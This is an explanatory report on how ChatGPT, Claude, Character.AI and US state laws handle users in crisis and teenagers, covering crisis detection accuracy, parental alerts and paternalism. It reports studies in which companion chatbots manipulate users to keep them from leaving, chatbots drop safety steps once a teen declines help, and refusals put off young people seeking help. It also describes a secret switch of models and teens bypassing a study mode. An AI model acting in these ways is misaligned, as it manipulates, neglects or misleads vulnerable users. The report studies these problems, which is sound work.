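To know in advance what ChatGPT would do with her two sentences, Dana would have to piece together announcements OpenAI has made since August 2025. The answer depends on her age, whether she has named a contact, and whether she threatens to harm herself or someone else. Anthropic and Character.AI have made different choices.

| Measure | Introduced | Can the user refuse it? |
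|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: break reminder | August 2025 | Yes, with one tap |
| ChatGPT: switch to another model in sensitive conversations | September 2025 | No, but the user can keep talking |
| ChatGPT: parental controls and alerts | September 2025 | Not setting by setting, but a teenager can unlink the account |
| ChatGPT: age prediction | January 2026 | An adult can correct a mistake by proving their age |
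| ChatGPT: Trusted Contact | May 2026 | Yes, it is off until an adult sets it up |
| Claude: ending a conversation | August 2025 | No, but the user can start another |
| Claude: crisis banner | By December 2025 | Yes |
| Character.AI: notice after an hour | Announced December 2024 | Yes |
| Character.AI: no open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025 | No |

### How the measures work

ChatGPT's parental controls are easier to escape than they look. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set quiet hours and switch off features such as voice. The teenager can't change these settings, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. But the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends both the restrictions and the alerts, as the security company Bitdefender points out. So Leo couldn't move his quiet hours to a later time, but he could unlink the accounts, and his mother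 would get a message saying so.

Some settings are even easier to get around. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a mode that coaches students instead of giving them answers. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the basis for Common Sense Media's "unacceptable risk" rating, reports that teenagers can leave this mode by deleting a short prefix from their message. Teenagers cannot, however, turn off a filter on sensitive content.

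All this applies only if OpenAI knows the user is a teenager. Its age prediction model estimates age from signs such as when someone is active and what they discuss. The institute's testers registered accounts as adults and then wrote that they were 13, but over many days none of the accounts switched to the teenage version.

When OpenAI's systems detect that a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's may be in danger, human reviewers look at the case. If they agree, they try to reach the parent by every available channel within a few hours. Bitdefender reports that the parent gets a warning and advice on how to talk about it, but not the teenager's exact words. If reviewers can't reach a parent and believe the teenager is in danger, OpenAI may contact the police. In July 2026, the company also began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according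 to its Swedish page on parental controls, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar*.

Adults can opt in to ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature by naming one adult, who has a week to accept, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* explains that if the system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that the contact may be notified and encourages the user to reach out to them directly. Reviewers then decide whether to send an alert, which includes nothing from the chat. OpenAI aims to finish that review in under an hour.

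Naming a trusted contact is a mild form of precommitment. Dana could name her sister on a calm afternoon, but heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* notes that users can remove a contact at any time, so she could also remove her sister at two in the morning. The advance warning is considerate, but it also lets Dana know when to remove her.

If Dana had not named anyone, ChatGPT would offer her hotline numbers and perhaps move her to a more cautious model. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. The evidence from crisis lines best supports bringing a counsellor into the conversation, which none of these measures would do.

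Anthropic restricts its Claude app to adults and mostly offers safety interventions rather than imposing them. In December 2025 it described a detector that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm risk and shows a banner with crisis services in the user's country.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end a conversation in extreme cases of persistent abuse, as part of its research into whether AI models might have welfare of their own. The ability is meant to protect the model, which isn't the reason Adam Raine's parents had in mind, and it isn't a safety intervention in the sense used here. Anthropic told the models not to use it when someone might be about to harm themselves or others, which suggests that the company thinks ending the conversation is the wrong response to a person in crisis.

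In about a year, Character.AI went from showing a notice that users could dismiss to banning users under 18 from open-ended chat. It announced the ban in October 2025, while Megan Garcia's lawsuit and others were pending, and said it would take effect by 25 November. Until then, it limited these users to two hours of chat a day at first and lowered the limit as the date approached. They could still make stories and videos with the characters.

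The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that the first bidder for the app wanted a court order letting it take over users' chats without asking the users again. In December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction, subject to court approval, and would not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. Adult users' data goes with the platform. This gives someone in Dana's position another reason to hesitate before confiding in a companion chatbot.

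### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal later reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI's rule for police referrals required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company decided that the conversations didn't meet that standard. It banned the account but did not alert the police.

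On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

Later that month OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had widened its criteria. Reviewers could now refer a case even if the user had not discussed a target, a method and a time. The company said it would have reported the June account under the new criteria. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town.

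The ban achieved very little. It closed the account OpenAI was watching, but it didn't stop Van Rootselaar from opening another or inform anyone who could have visited her. Banning a user is one of the most severe measures a service can take, but on its own it protects other people only if the account was what made the person dangerous.

It's less clear what a referral would have achieved. The police said afterwards that they already knew the household. Officers had gone there several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns, which their owner later got back. They might have acted on the messages or just filed them with the earlier reports.

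Hindsight also makes the decision look easier than it was. The public knows about this account because of the shooting, but doesn't know how many other people wrote similar things, lost their accounts and never hurt anyone. OpenAI had defended its high threshold partly by arguing that an unexpected police visit can distress a young person and their family.

The case has limited bearing on Dana. Under Mill's harm principle, society may restrain someone who threatens others, so a person who would never override Dana's refusal could still support referring a credible murder threat to the police. The case does support having a trained person review a flagged account before the company closes it, with a clear rule to follow and someone to call.

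### Do the alerts reach parents?

Parents can act on an alert only if it arrives, and two tests in 2026 suggest that it often doesn't.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, published the first of these, *Safety Not Found*, on 23 November. Its researchers set up ChatGPT accounts for four imaginary 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Ireland, and linked each to a parent's account. They waited at least a day, then asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions from each account about eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm.

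Brinsa recounts that the same script led to different responses in four families. The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. Partway through, OpenAI also paused the Irish teenager's account and told the parent. The American and Canadian parents received nothing, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days.

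The Center says the alerts failed in "almost all cases", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). This is compatible with the alerts failing two parents out of four if the Center was counting conversations instead of families. One alert may be enough for a parent, but none of the alerts concerned eating disorders, which OpenAI had said in August it was adding to the system.

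The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, including some that put crisis resources next to dangerous information. They then pressed the chatbot for up to 20 more minutes on each safe answer, and the harmful total rose to 98. The higher total measures how the chatbot responds to someone who keeps trying, not what a typical teenager sees. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the method isn't applied consistently across AI products.

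In the second test, the Youth AI Safety Institute received no alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts, even though its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Alerts came only from accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. In all, the system sent two alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

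The British and Irish alerts don't fit the institute's explanation well, because the researchers had linked those accounts only shortly before. OpenAI may have changed the system between the two tests, or the reviewers may have been inconsistent. Four accounts are too few to show that the country mattered. Reviewers may also have recognised some conversations as tests, since few teenagers in distress work through a list of questions.

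Either way, if Leo's mother gets no alerts, that doesn't mean he is safe. The institute worries that ChatGPT for Teens could give parents false confidence, and a parent who relies on alerts may ask fewer questions.

### Goodbyes, reminders and warnings

A break reminder competes with everything else the chatbot says, and some companion chatbots pressure users to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 real goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In 37% of them, the chatbot used one of six tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or writing as though they needed permission to leave. One of the apps never used these tactics, so companies can avoid them.

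The researchers then tried the tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and the tactics made them more likely to say they would leave the app for good.

Suppose Leo says good night at eleven and the chatbot replies that it was just about to tell him a secret. If he writes back, that is poor evidence that he wanted to stay up, and stopping the chatbot from sending such replies would not take away anything he had chosen.

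Other reminders tell users that they are talking to an AI tool, as ChatGPT for Teens may do. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that such messages could hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Most users already know that the chatbot isn't a person, and some confide in it for that reason, because it won't judge them or gossip. The reminder may make loneliness more painful for someone with nobody else to talk to. In the worst case, it could strengthen a wish to leave the human world and join the chatbot.

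The argument draws on related research, not a trial of reminders, but it is plausible for Dana. At two in the morning, a banner telling her that nobody is really there could be cruel, whereas an offer to bring in a real person would convey the same fact and give her something to do about it.

The field study of Safety Nudges, the browser tool that labels problems in chatbots' replies, offers a little evidence of how people receive such warnings. Elangovan and colleagues hid the labels for the first week and showed them in the second, when the tool flagged about 44% of replies. Users rated 80% of the overconfidence warnings helpful, but only 42% of the warnings about a chatbot presenting itself as human.

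Participants challenged, fact-checked or asked for sources after 8.7% of flagged replies in the first week, when they couldn't see the flags, and after 10.8% in the second week, when they could. The difference could easily be chance. They reported looking for other viewpoints less often while the tool was on. One participant said it made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", which resembles the false confidence that alerts could give parents.

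The study had no comparison group, so other changes between the two weeks may have affected the results. Only one of more than a thousand conversations was mainly about mental health.

### Refusals by chatbots and by teenagers

Refusing to discuss a topic is a small intervention that a chatbot imposes on its user, and people who work with children don't always consider it safe. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. Each practitioner saw two or three invented messages from young people in trouble, each with two real chatbot replies, and considered whether the replies would leave the child better or worse off.

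The practitioners thought a chatbot should connect children with human support. They favoured replies that made the risks clear, asked about the child's situation and pointed to a trusted person. They thought some replies that looked appropriate could still do harm in practice. Cha and colleagues argue that a refusal may put off a young person already reluctant to ask for help. The interviews covered single exchanges and recorded professional opinion, not what happened to any child.

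A chatbot also has to respond when the user is the one who refuses. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which included 106 scenarios. One AI model played a teenager aged 13 to 17, and another graded the chatbot's replies against 22 safety criteria.

To isolate the effect of a refusal, the researchers let each conversation run until the chatbot suggested some form of help, such as telling a parent. They then copied the conversation and continued both versions, with the teenager agreeing in one and declining in the other. Because the two versions were identical up to that point, a consistent difference afterwards must come from the teenager's answer.

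When the teenager declined help, the chatbots failed the criterion on emotional dependence 17.6 percentage points more often, and 17 of the 18 got worse. The researchers also ran the test with a few added sentences, which a company could include in its chatbot's instructions, giving the user's age range and telling the chatbot to encourage support from trusted people. These sentences restricted no users, and with them, declining help raised the failure rate by only 1.6 points.

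Some chatbots record their reasoning before they reply, and these records suggest that a user's refusal can keep a chatbot from acting on a risk it has noticed. In 6% of the cases examined, the chatbot noticed a risk but skipped or delayed a step that the criteria required, almost always because the teenager had said no. In one case, the chatbot concluded that it "won't push resources". In another, it recognised that the teenager was still thinking about self-harm but chose not to ask about it.

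Someone who puts autonomy first might defend the first decision but not the second. A Samaritans volunteer who accepts that a caller doesn't want an ambulance keeps asking how the caller is. Dana refused a phone number when she dismissed the hotline card, but she didn't ask the chatbot to drop the subject.

Mock and colleagues also tested what happens when a teenager pushes back after a chatbot refuses a request, such as one for a diagnosis. Without the added instruction, pushback raised failures by 11.8 points on mental health diagnosis and 11.9 points on help with substance misuse. With the instruction, the increases were 9.9 and 4.0 points.

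No real teenagers took part, so the study shows how chatbots respond to a refusal but not whether a better response would change what a teenager does next. An AI model graded the replies. In a check of 58 replies, its agreement with clinicians was moderately good, at 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Rerouting and the loss of a companion

In September 2025, some paying subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o, a model many of them found warm, were furious to discover that OpenAI was sending their emotional messages to a different model. They complained that OpenAI was treating adults like children and hadn't told them about the switch. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, replied that the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

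Online complaints can't show how common the anger was. OpenAI also had a good reason for the switch, as clinicians working with the company found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in sensitive conversations. Much of the objection was to the secrecy, which OpenAI could have avoided with a one-line notice. But an abrupt change of tone just after Dana had confided something might feel to her like rejection, so the new model's reply should explain the switch and continue from what she wrote.

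Losing a companion altogether can be much worse. In February 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role play. Shortly before, Italy's data protection authority had acted against the app, partly over risks to children. People who thought of their chatbot as a partner found it suddenly cold. Moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted suicide prevention resources. In March, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

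De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) and found that many users felt their companion had become someone else, and that those users were more likely to mourn. The company hadn't closed accounts or limited users' hours, so a service can't judge how much a measure will affect users only by how much access it takes away.

Before its ban took effect, Character.AI gave teenage users about four weeks' notice and a shrinking daily allowance, which was probably kinder than an overnight change. Their reactions were mixed. TechCrunch quoted one who was angry about the ban but also happy, because it might finally end an addiction. Sarah Conly would predict this response from people whose habits work against their own goals, but one comment doesn't show how most of the teenagers felt, or how they were sleeping a month later.

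### What a fair trial would count

None of these chatbot studies randomly assigned users to either an offered measure or an imposed one. So they can't show whether Dana would be safer if a counsellor joined her conversation without asking, or whether Leo would sleep better with a locked bedtime than with a reminder.

Leo's trial would be fairly easy to run. Families could agree to have their teenager randomly assigned a reminder, a limit the teenager could change from the next day, or a limit only a parent could lift. The main outcome should be sleep, which a wristband can record. Researchers should also track use of other apps, including other chatbots, and ask the teenagers afterwards whether they would keep the limit.

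For Dana, a trial could compare a very good offer of a counsellor with a counsellor who joins automatically, so that nobody would get less than good care. The outcome that matters most is suicide attempts and deaths, which are rare enough to require a very large trial. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the average risk across the two groups and *d* is the difference the trial should be able to detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of flagged users attempt suicide within three months after an offer and 0.8% do so after an imposed contact. Then *p* is 0.009, *d* is 0.002, and each group needs about 36,000 people. That is far beyond most university studies, but both groups together would be only about 6% of the 1.2 million people who may show signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT in a single week.

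Such a trial should also record police visits, hospital stays and the distress of people who were never in danger, as well as whether users went on to speak to anyone or left for another service. Some weeks later, when users are calmer, researchers should ask them whether they are glad of what the service did. Their answers would come closer to Sunstein's standard, "as judged by themselves", than whether they dismissed a card late at night.

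Randomly assigning individuals would still not show whether imposed contact makes people afraid to write honestly, because that fear would affect everyone who hears about the policy, including those in the other group. To measure this effect, a company would have to introduce and announce the policy in some regions before others. It would then need anonymous surveys in both sets of regions, because a drop in the number of people mentioning suicide to the chatbot could mean either that fewer were suicidal or that more were hiding it.

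## Can a service tell who needs an intervention?

A counsellor can join Dana's conversation only if the service has picked it out from hundreds of millions of others. The service can show everyone a hotline link, because it barely inconveniences people who don't need it. But a measure that users can't refuse has to reach the right people, so the case for imposing it depends on how well the service can identify them.

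### How detection works

Detection usually starts with a classifier, a small AI model that sorts text into categories. Anthropic runs one on conversations in its Claude app to decide when to show the crisis banner. The company sets a threshold for how worrying a message must look before the classifier flags it. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more people who are safe. OpenAI said that when ChatGPT let through content it should have blocked, the classifier had usually underestimated how serious the content was.

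A model quick enough to check every message can easily misread one. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two checks. A classifier reads each new message together with the earlier ones. If it flags a risk, a slower model assesses whether the danger is real, trying to rule out metaphors, exaggeration and accounts of past crises. If that model confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot clinical guidance for its reply, which can help the user without restricting them. In simulated conversations, the estimated chance of a proper response rose from 63% to 89% with GPT-5-chat, and from 28% to 88% with a smaller open model.

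Some warning signs appear only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier chats that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. In the company's tests of difficult cases spanning several conversations, safe responses on suicide and self-harm improved by 39%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes.

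Human reviewers make the final check before OpenAI alerts a trusted contact, but OpenAI warns that an alert still may not reflect exactly what the person is going through.

### How often detectors are right

A detector's catch rate is the share of people in danger whom it flags, and its false-flag rate is the share of everyone else whom it flags.

Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter made by the health company Verily on 1,800 simulated messages and 794 messages from an outside dataset. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test on 250 Reddit posts. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, used real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations, and the researchers compared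 the clinicians' judgements with the output of an AI model given each conversation in full.

| Test | Material | Catch rate | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | Simulated messages | 99.0% | 0.8% |
| Nelson and colleagues | Outside messages | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Areias and colleagues | Simulated conversations | 92% | 15% |
| *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening* | Reddit posts | 90% | About 23% |
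| Stamatis and colleagues | Real conversations | 100% (6 of 6) | 0.8% |

Verily's filter did best on a test where crisis messages were easy to tell from harmless ones. About 91% of the simulated crisis messages stated the danger outright, while the harmless ones were about things like appointments and insurance. On messages from outside that test, the filter wrongly flagged harmless messages at a rate about 17 times higher.

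The false flags on Reddit came from forums for people with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder. The researchers treated every post there as safe, so some of those flags may have been correct. But many people write about illness or grief in bleak terms without being in danger, and a detector can easily flag them by mistake.

The Ash result is the most relevant because real users wrote the messages. But it includes only six cases, so the true catch rate could be as low as 54%. The model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe conversations, but these made up five of its 11 flags. Many of the researchers who tested Ash, the Verily filter and the two-check system work for the companies behind them.

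A larger audit of Ash shows the value of more than one safeguard. In 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thinking or self-harm that Ash's classifier had missed. The chatbot itself had given crisis resources in 77 of them.

Companies sometimes deliberately accept false positives. Under Anthropic's protocol, the crisis banner also appears for fiction about suicide and requests for advice on helping someone else. Seeing an unneeded banner does a novelist little harm, but the same flag would be a very poor reason to send the police.

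### Hints and late warnings

Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) warn in *TherapyProbe* that chatbots may miss euphemisms, including one much like Dana's sentences about not wanting to wake up. The three open-source mental health chatbots they tested gave suitable crisis resources in response to 85% to 92% of direct crisis messages. But all three sometimes missed growing danger when a simulated patient only hinted at suicide over several messages.

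Telling a chatbot to be careful may not help it notice indirect signs of risk. In Mock and colleagues' simulated teenage conversations, adding a few instructions cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond properly to indirect suicide risk stayed at 52%.

Some users describe their distress in a private code. One Ash user explained a system in which shapes stood for things like suicidal thoughts and colours for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't react.

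Grief can also hide a real suicide plan. In one test conversation in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a simulated widow told a companion chatbot that she was preparing to die. The chatbot answered warmly but gave no crisis resource in 20 turns. A detector would miss her if it ignored grief, but flagging all grief would interrupt many people who are only mourning.

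A correct flag can also come late. Areias and colleagues' system flagged about 21% of the unsafe conversations at least two messages after the psychologists did. The psychologists often disagreed about when the danger began, so part of the delay is a matter of judgement.

### Recognising distress and predicting suicide

Even a detector that interpreted every message correctly could identify only what people had expressed, not what they were going to do. Researchers have tried to predict suicide for decades, with poor results.

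*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from the previous 50 years and found that any single risk factor predicted suicide attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance. Prediction had not improved over that time. Clinicians form an overall impression rather than relying on single factors, as the review *Suicide risk assessment* points out, but Nelson and colleagues cite research in which clinicians did only slightly better than chance.

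Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies and found the algorithms no better than the older questionnaires, although machine learning was supposed to help by combining many factors. Only 6% to 17% of the people the algorithms flagged went on to die by suicide or go to hospital after harming themselves. Spittal, Guo and colleagues estimate that in the general population, where suicide is much rarer, about one flag in 1,000 would be right.

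Suicidal thoughts are also a weak predictor of suicide. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* describes a pooled analysis of patients with mood disorders, in which those who had suicidal thoughts were not significantly more likely to die by suicide than those who didn't.

Language models have since made it much easier to recognise distress in ordinary writing. A chatbot can also detect a crisis while it happens, whereas many older studies used medical records to try to predict events months ahead. That could matter because suicidal crises are often short. But the tests in the table compared detectors with clinicians' judgements or forum labels, not with what later happened to the writers, so they don't show that chatbots can predict who will attempt suicide.

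### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, about as many as OpenAI now reports. Suppose also that 0.15% of them, or 1.8 million people, show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, in line with OpenAI's 2025 estimate, and that the service's detector catches 95% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These two detector rates are invented, but they are better than most of the test results.

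The detector then flags 1.71 million people correctly and about 12 million wrongly, so the chance that a flag is right is

1.71 ÷ (1.71 + 11.98) ≈ 0.125

or about one in eight. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A user can show signs of planning without being in imminent danger. Suppose only 18,000 users, again an invented number, are in imminent danger, and a detector can find them with the same error rates.

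| What the detector looks for | False-flag rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of planning | 1% | 1.71 million | 12 million | 1 in 8 |
| Signs of planning | 0.1% | 1.71 million | 1.2 million | 59% |
| Imminent danger | 1% | 17,100 | 12 million | 1 in 700 |
| Imminent danger | 0.1% | 17,100 | 1.2 million | 1 in 70 |

Reducing false flags raises the share of correct flags far more than catching the few people the detector misses. If the detector caught everyone who showed signs of planning but still wrongly flagged 1% of the others, only about 13% of its flags would be correct.

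A false-flag rate of 1% per user per week is also harder to achieve than a rate of 1% per message or per conversation, which is how researchers usually measure errors. If each harmless conversation has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, someone who has 20 of them in a week has about an 18% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

### When a flag justifies imposing

The asymmetric paternalism test that Camerer and colleagues proposed also works for flags. Here *p* is the chance that a flag is right, *b* is the extra benefit of imposing a measure, rather than offering it, on someone in danger, and *c* is the cost of imposing it on someone who isn't. People who would have accepted the offer anyway add nothing to *b*. Adding *p* × *c* to both sides of *p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c* shows that the service should impose the measure when

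*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

If one flag in eight is right, *c* must be less than a seventh of *b*.

A short pause can easily be justified, such as one where the chatbot stops its usual conversation for five minutes and asks the user directly about suicide. Each person in danger has to gain more than seven wrongly flagged people lose together, which is 35 minutes and some irritation. Even a tiny chance of saving a life is worth that. But *b* can also be negative, as when a blank screen makes Dana feel worse, and then no level of accuracy in flagging users can justify the intervention.

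Routine police calls look much worse. More than 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, according to *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*. At that rate, about 2,000 of the 1.2 billion users would die by suicide in an average week. If police visits saved one in ten of them, and a detector for imminent danger wrongly flagged 1% of users that week, the police would make about 60,000 mistaken visits for every life saved.

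Some mistaken visits would also lead to involuntary commitment. Emanuel and colleagues estimated that commitment raised the risk of death by about one percentage point for patients whose need for it was borderline. If one mistaken visit in 600 led to a commitment with the same effect, the resulting deaths would equal the number of lives saved. This calculation is only illustrative, because people flagged by mistake may react differently from those patients. No police force could make 12 million mistaken visits a week, and trying would delay its response to real emergencies.

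### What human review adds

Reviewing flags raises *p*. Before review, the odds that a planning flag is right are 1 to 7. If reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones, a correct flag is 18 times as likely to be confirmed as a wrong one. The odds that a confirmed flag is right are then 18 to 7, or about 72%. That could justify having a counsellor join the conversation without asking the user first.

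For imminent danger, the same review raises *p* only from one in 700 to about one in 40, so a reviewer's reading of the transcript is still a weak basis for calling the police. A counsellor who talks to Dana can learn things that aren't in the transcript.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers and the detector make different mistakes, although both read the same ambiguous words. Experts don't always agree with each other. When Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as a threat to others if even one psychologist did, 84% of the system's threat flags were right. When they required a majority, the figure fell to 55%.

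Reviewing all 13.7 million planning flags at five minutes each would take more than 28,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its reviewers for trusted-contact alerts as a small team. A company could add another automated check or raise the threshold, but it would then probably miss some people in danger.

### Working out who is a child

A service can count Leo's hours without reading his messages, but it also has to establish that he is 15. OpenAI says its age prediction model also uses how long the account has existed and the user's stated age. Anthropic, which doesn't allow minors to use Claude, flags users who say they are under 18 and was developing a classifier to detect subtler signs.

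The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million underage users a week, that error rate would leave about 12 million people like Leo without protections for teenagers.

The system can also mistake adults for minors. Suppose 100 million of the 1.2 billion users are minors, and the system catches 88% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults (a rate invented for illustration). About 62% of its flags would be right, far more than for suicidal planning, because teenagers are much more common than people in crisis. A mistaken bedtime lock also does little harm and is easy to undo, so the rule permits bedtime locks more readily than police visits.

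However, adults have to give up some privacy to correct a wrong age prediction. They can prove their age through Persona, an identity-checking company, which may ask for a selfie video or an official ID. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who resented having to hand over more personal information because the system had misjudged them. Adults may face this more than once, since OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that a later prediction can move someone from the adult version to the teenage one. Where the law requires age checks, this loss of privacy may be unavoidable.

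### Costs the rule leaves out

The decision rule counts only the people a detector flags, but the detector has to scan everyone. The service in the example checks the private conversations of 1.2 billion people to look for 1.8 million, or about 670 people for each one it is trying to find.

Let *F* be the number of flags, *N* the number of users and *m* the average cost to each user of being monitored. The whole scheme is worthwhile only if

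*F* × (*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*) > *N* × *m*

With 13.7 million flags and 1.2 billion users, the average net benefit of a flag must be about 88 times the harm of monitoring one person for monitoring to break even. Many users may hardly mind being monitored, because the chatbot has to process their messages anyway to reply. Others would mind a great deal, especially if the company keeps notes about them or shows their messages to an employee. In the example, reviewers would read the private messages of about 12 million people a week who had shown no signs of suicidal planning.

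A hotline card that appears only after a flag requires the same scanning, so this drawback isn't limited to imposed measures. A help button always on the screen doesn't require scanning, but Dana would have to decide to press it.

Imposing measures can also make detection worse. Mock and colleagues cite research in which teenagers often feared that confiding in a health provider would lead to a call to their parents. Suppose half of the users with suicidal plans stopped mentioning them for fear of the consequences. The number of correct flags would halve while the number of wrong ones stayed the same, and *p* would fall from one in eight to about one in fifteen.

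## What the law now imposes

American lawmakers have mostly required chatbot companies to offer safety interventions rather than impose them, and an offer does little harm when a detector flags the wrong person. Users under 18 are the main exception. In 2027, California will start imposing time limits on them that only a parent can change, and New York will bar chatbots from acting as their companions.

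The table runs roughly from the measures that are easiest to refuse to the hardest. The last row is a bill that failed.

| Law | Starts | Main measure | Who can refuse or lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Crisis referrals, and notices that the chatbot is an AI | The user, by ignoring them |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Crisis referrals, and break reminders for known minors | The user, by ignoring them |
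| Oregon's SB 1546 | January 2027 | "Additional intervention" if suicidal statements continue after a referral | Depends on what the company chooses |
| California's Adam's Law | July 2027 for its main duties | One hour per session and two hours a day for under-18s | A parent |
| New York's S9051B | January 2027 | No companion features for under-18s | Nobody, until the user turns 18 |
| California's AB 1988 | Failed in 2026 | A pause after two crisis messages, until a person reviews them | The company's reviewer |

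### Offers that companies must make

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). It forbids companies to provide a companion unless it has a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The requirement applies to users of any age. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

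Companies must also tell users that they are talking to an AI, at the start of each session and every three hours, according to the Rockland County Business Journal. Dana, three hours into her conversation, would be due for a reminder. It might not help her, because Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that such reminders can make loneliness more painful.

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, also requires crisis referrals for users of any age. It requires a notice that the chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

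The card that Dana dismissed would probably satisfy the referral duty in both states. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies on much the same offer. But California also requires a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and that requirement is closer to the Raines' complaint.

From July 2027, companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). Oregon will require companies to publish a similar count. Neither count will show whether users accepted the help.

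*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer users to help if they express suicidal thoughts. Ten also have extra protections for minors, such as parental controls or limits on manipulative design. Connecticut's law is stricter and forbids companies to offer minors a chatbot that could foreseeably engage in certain harmful interactions.

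These laws don't all cover the same chatbots. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it probably includes some general-purpose products. Oregon's covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes Oregon's definition as narrower, with more exemptions.

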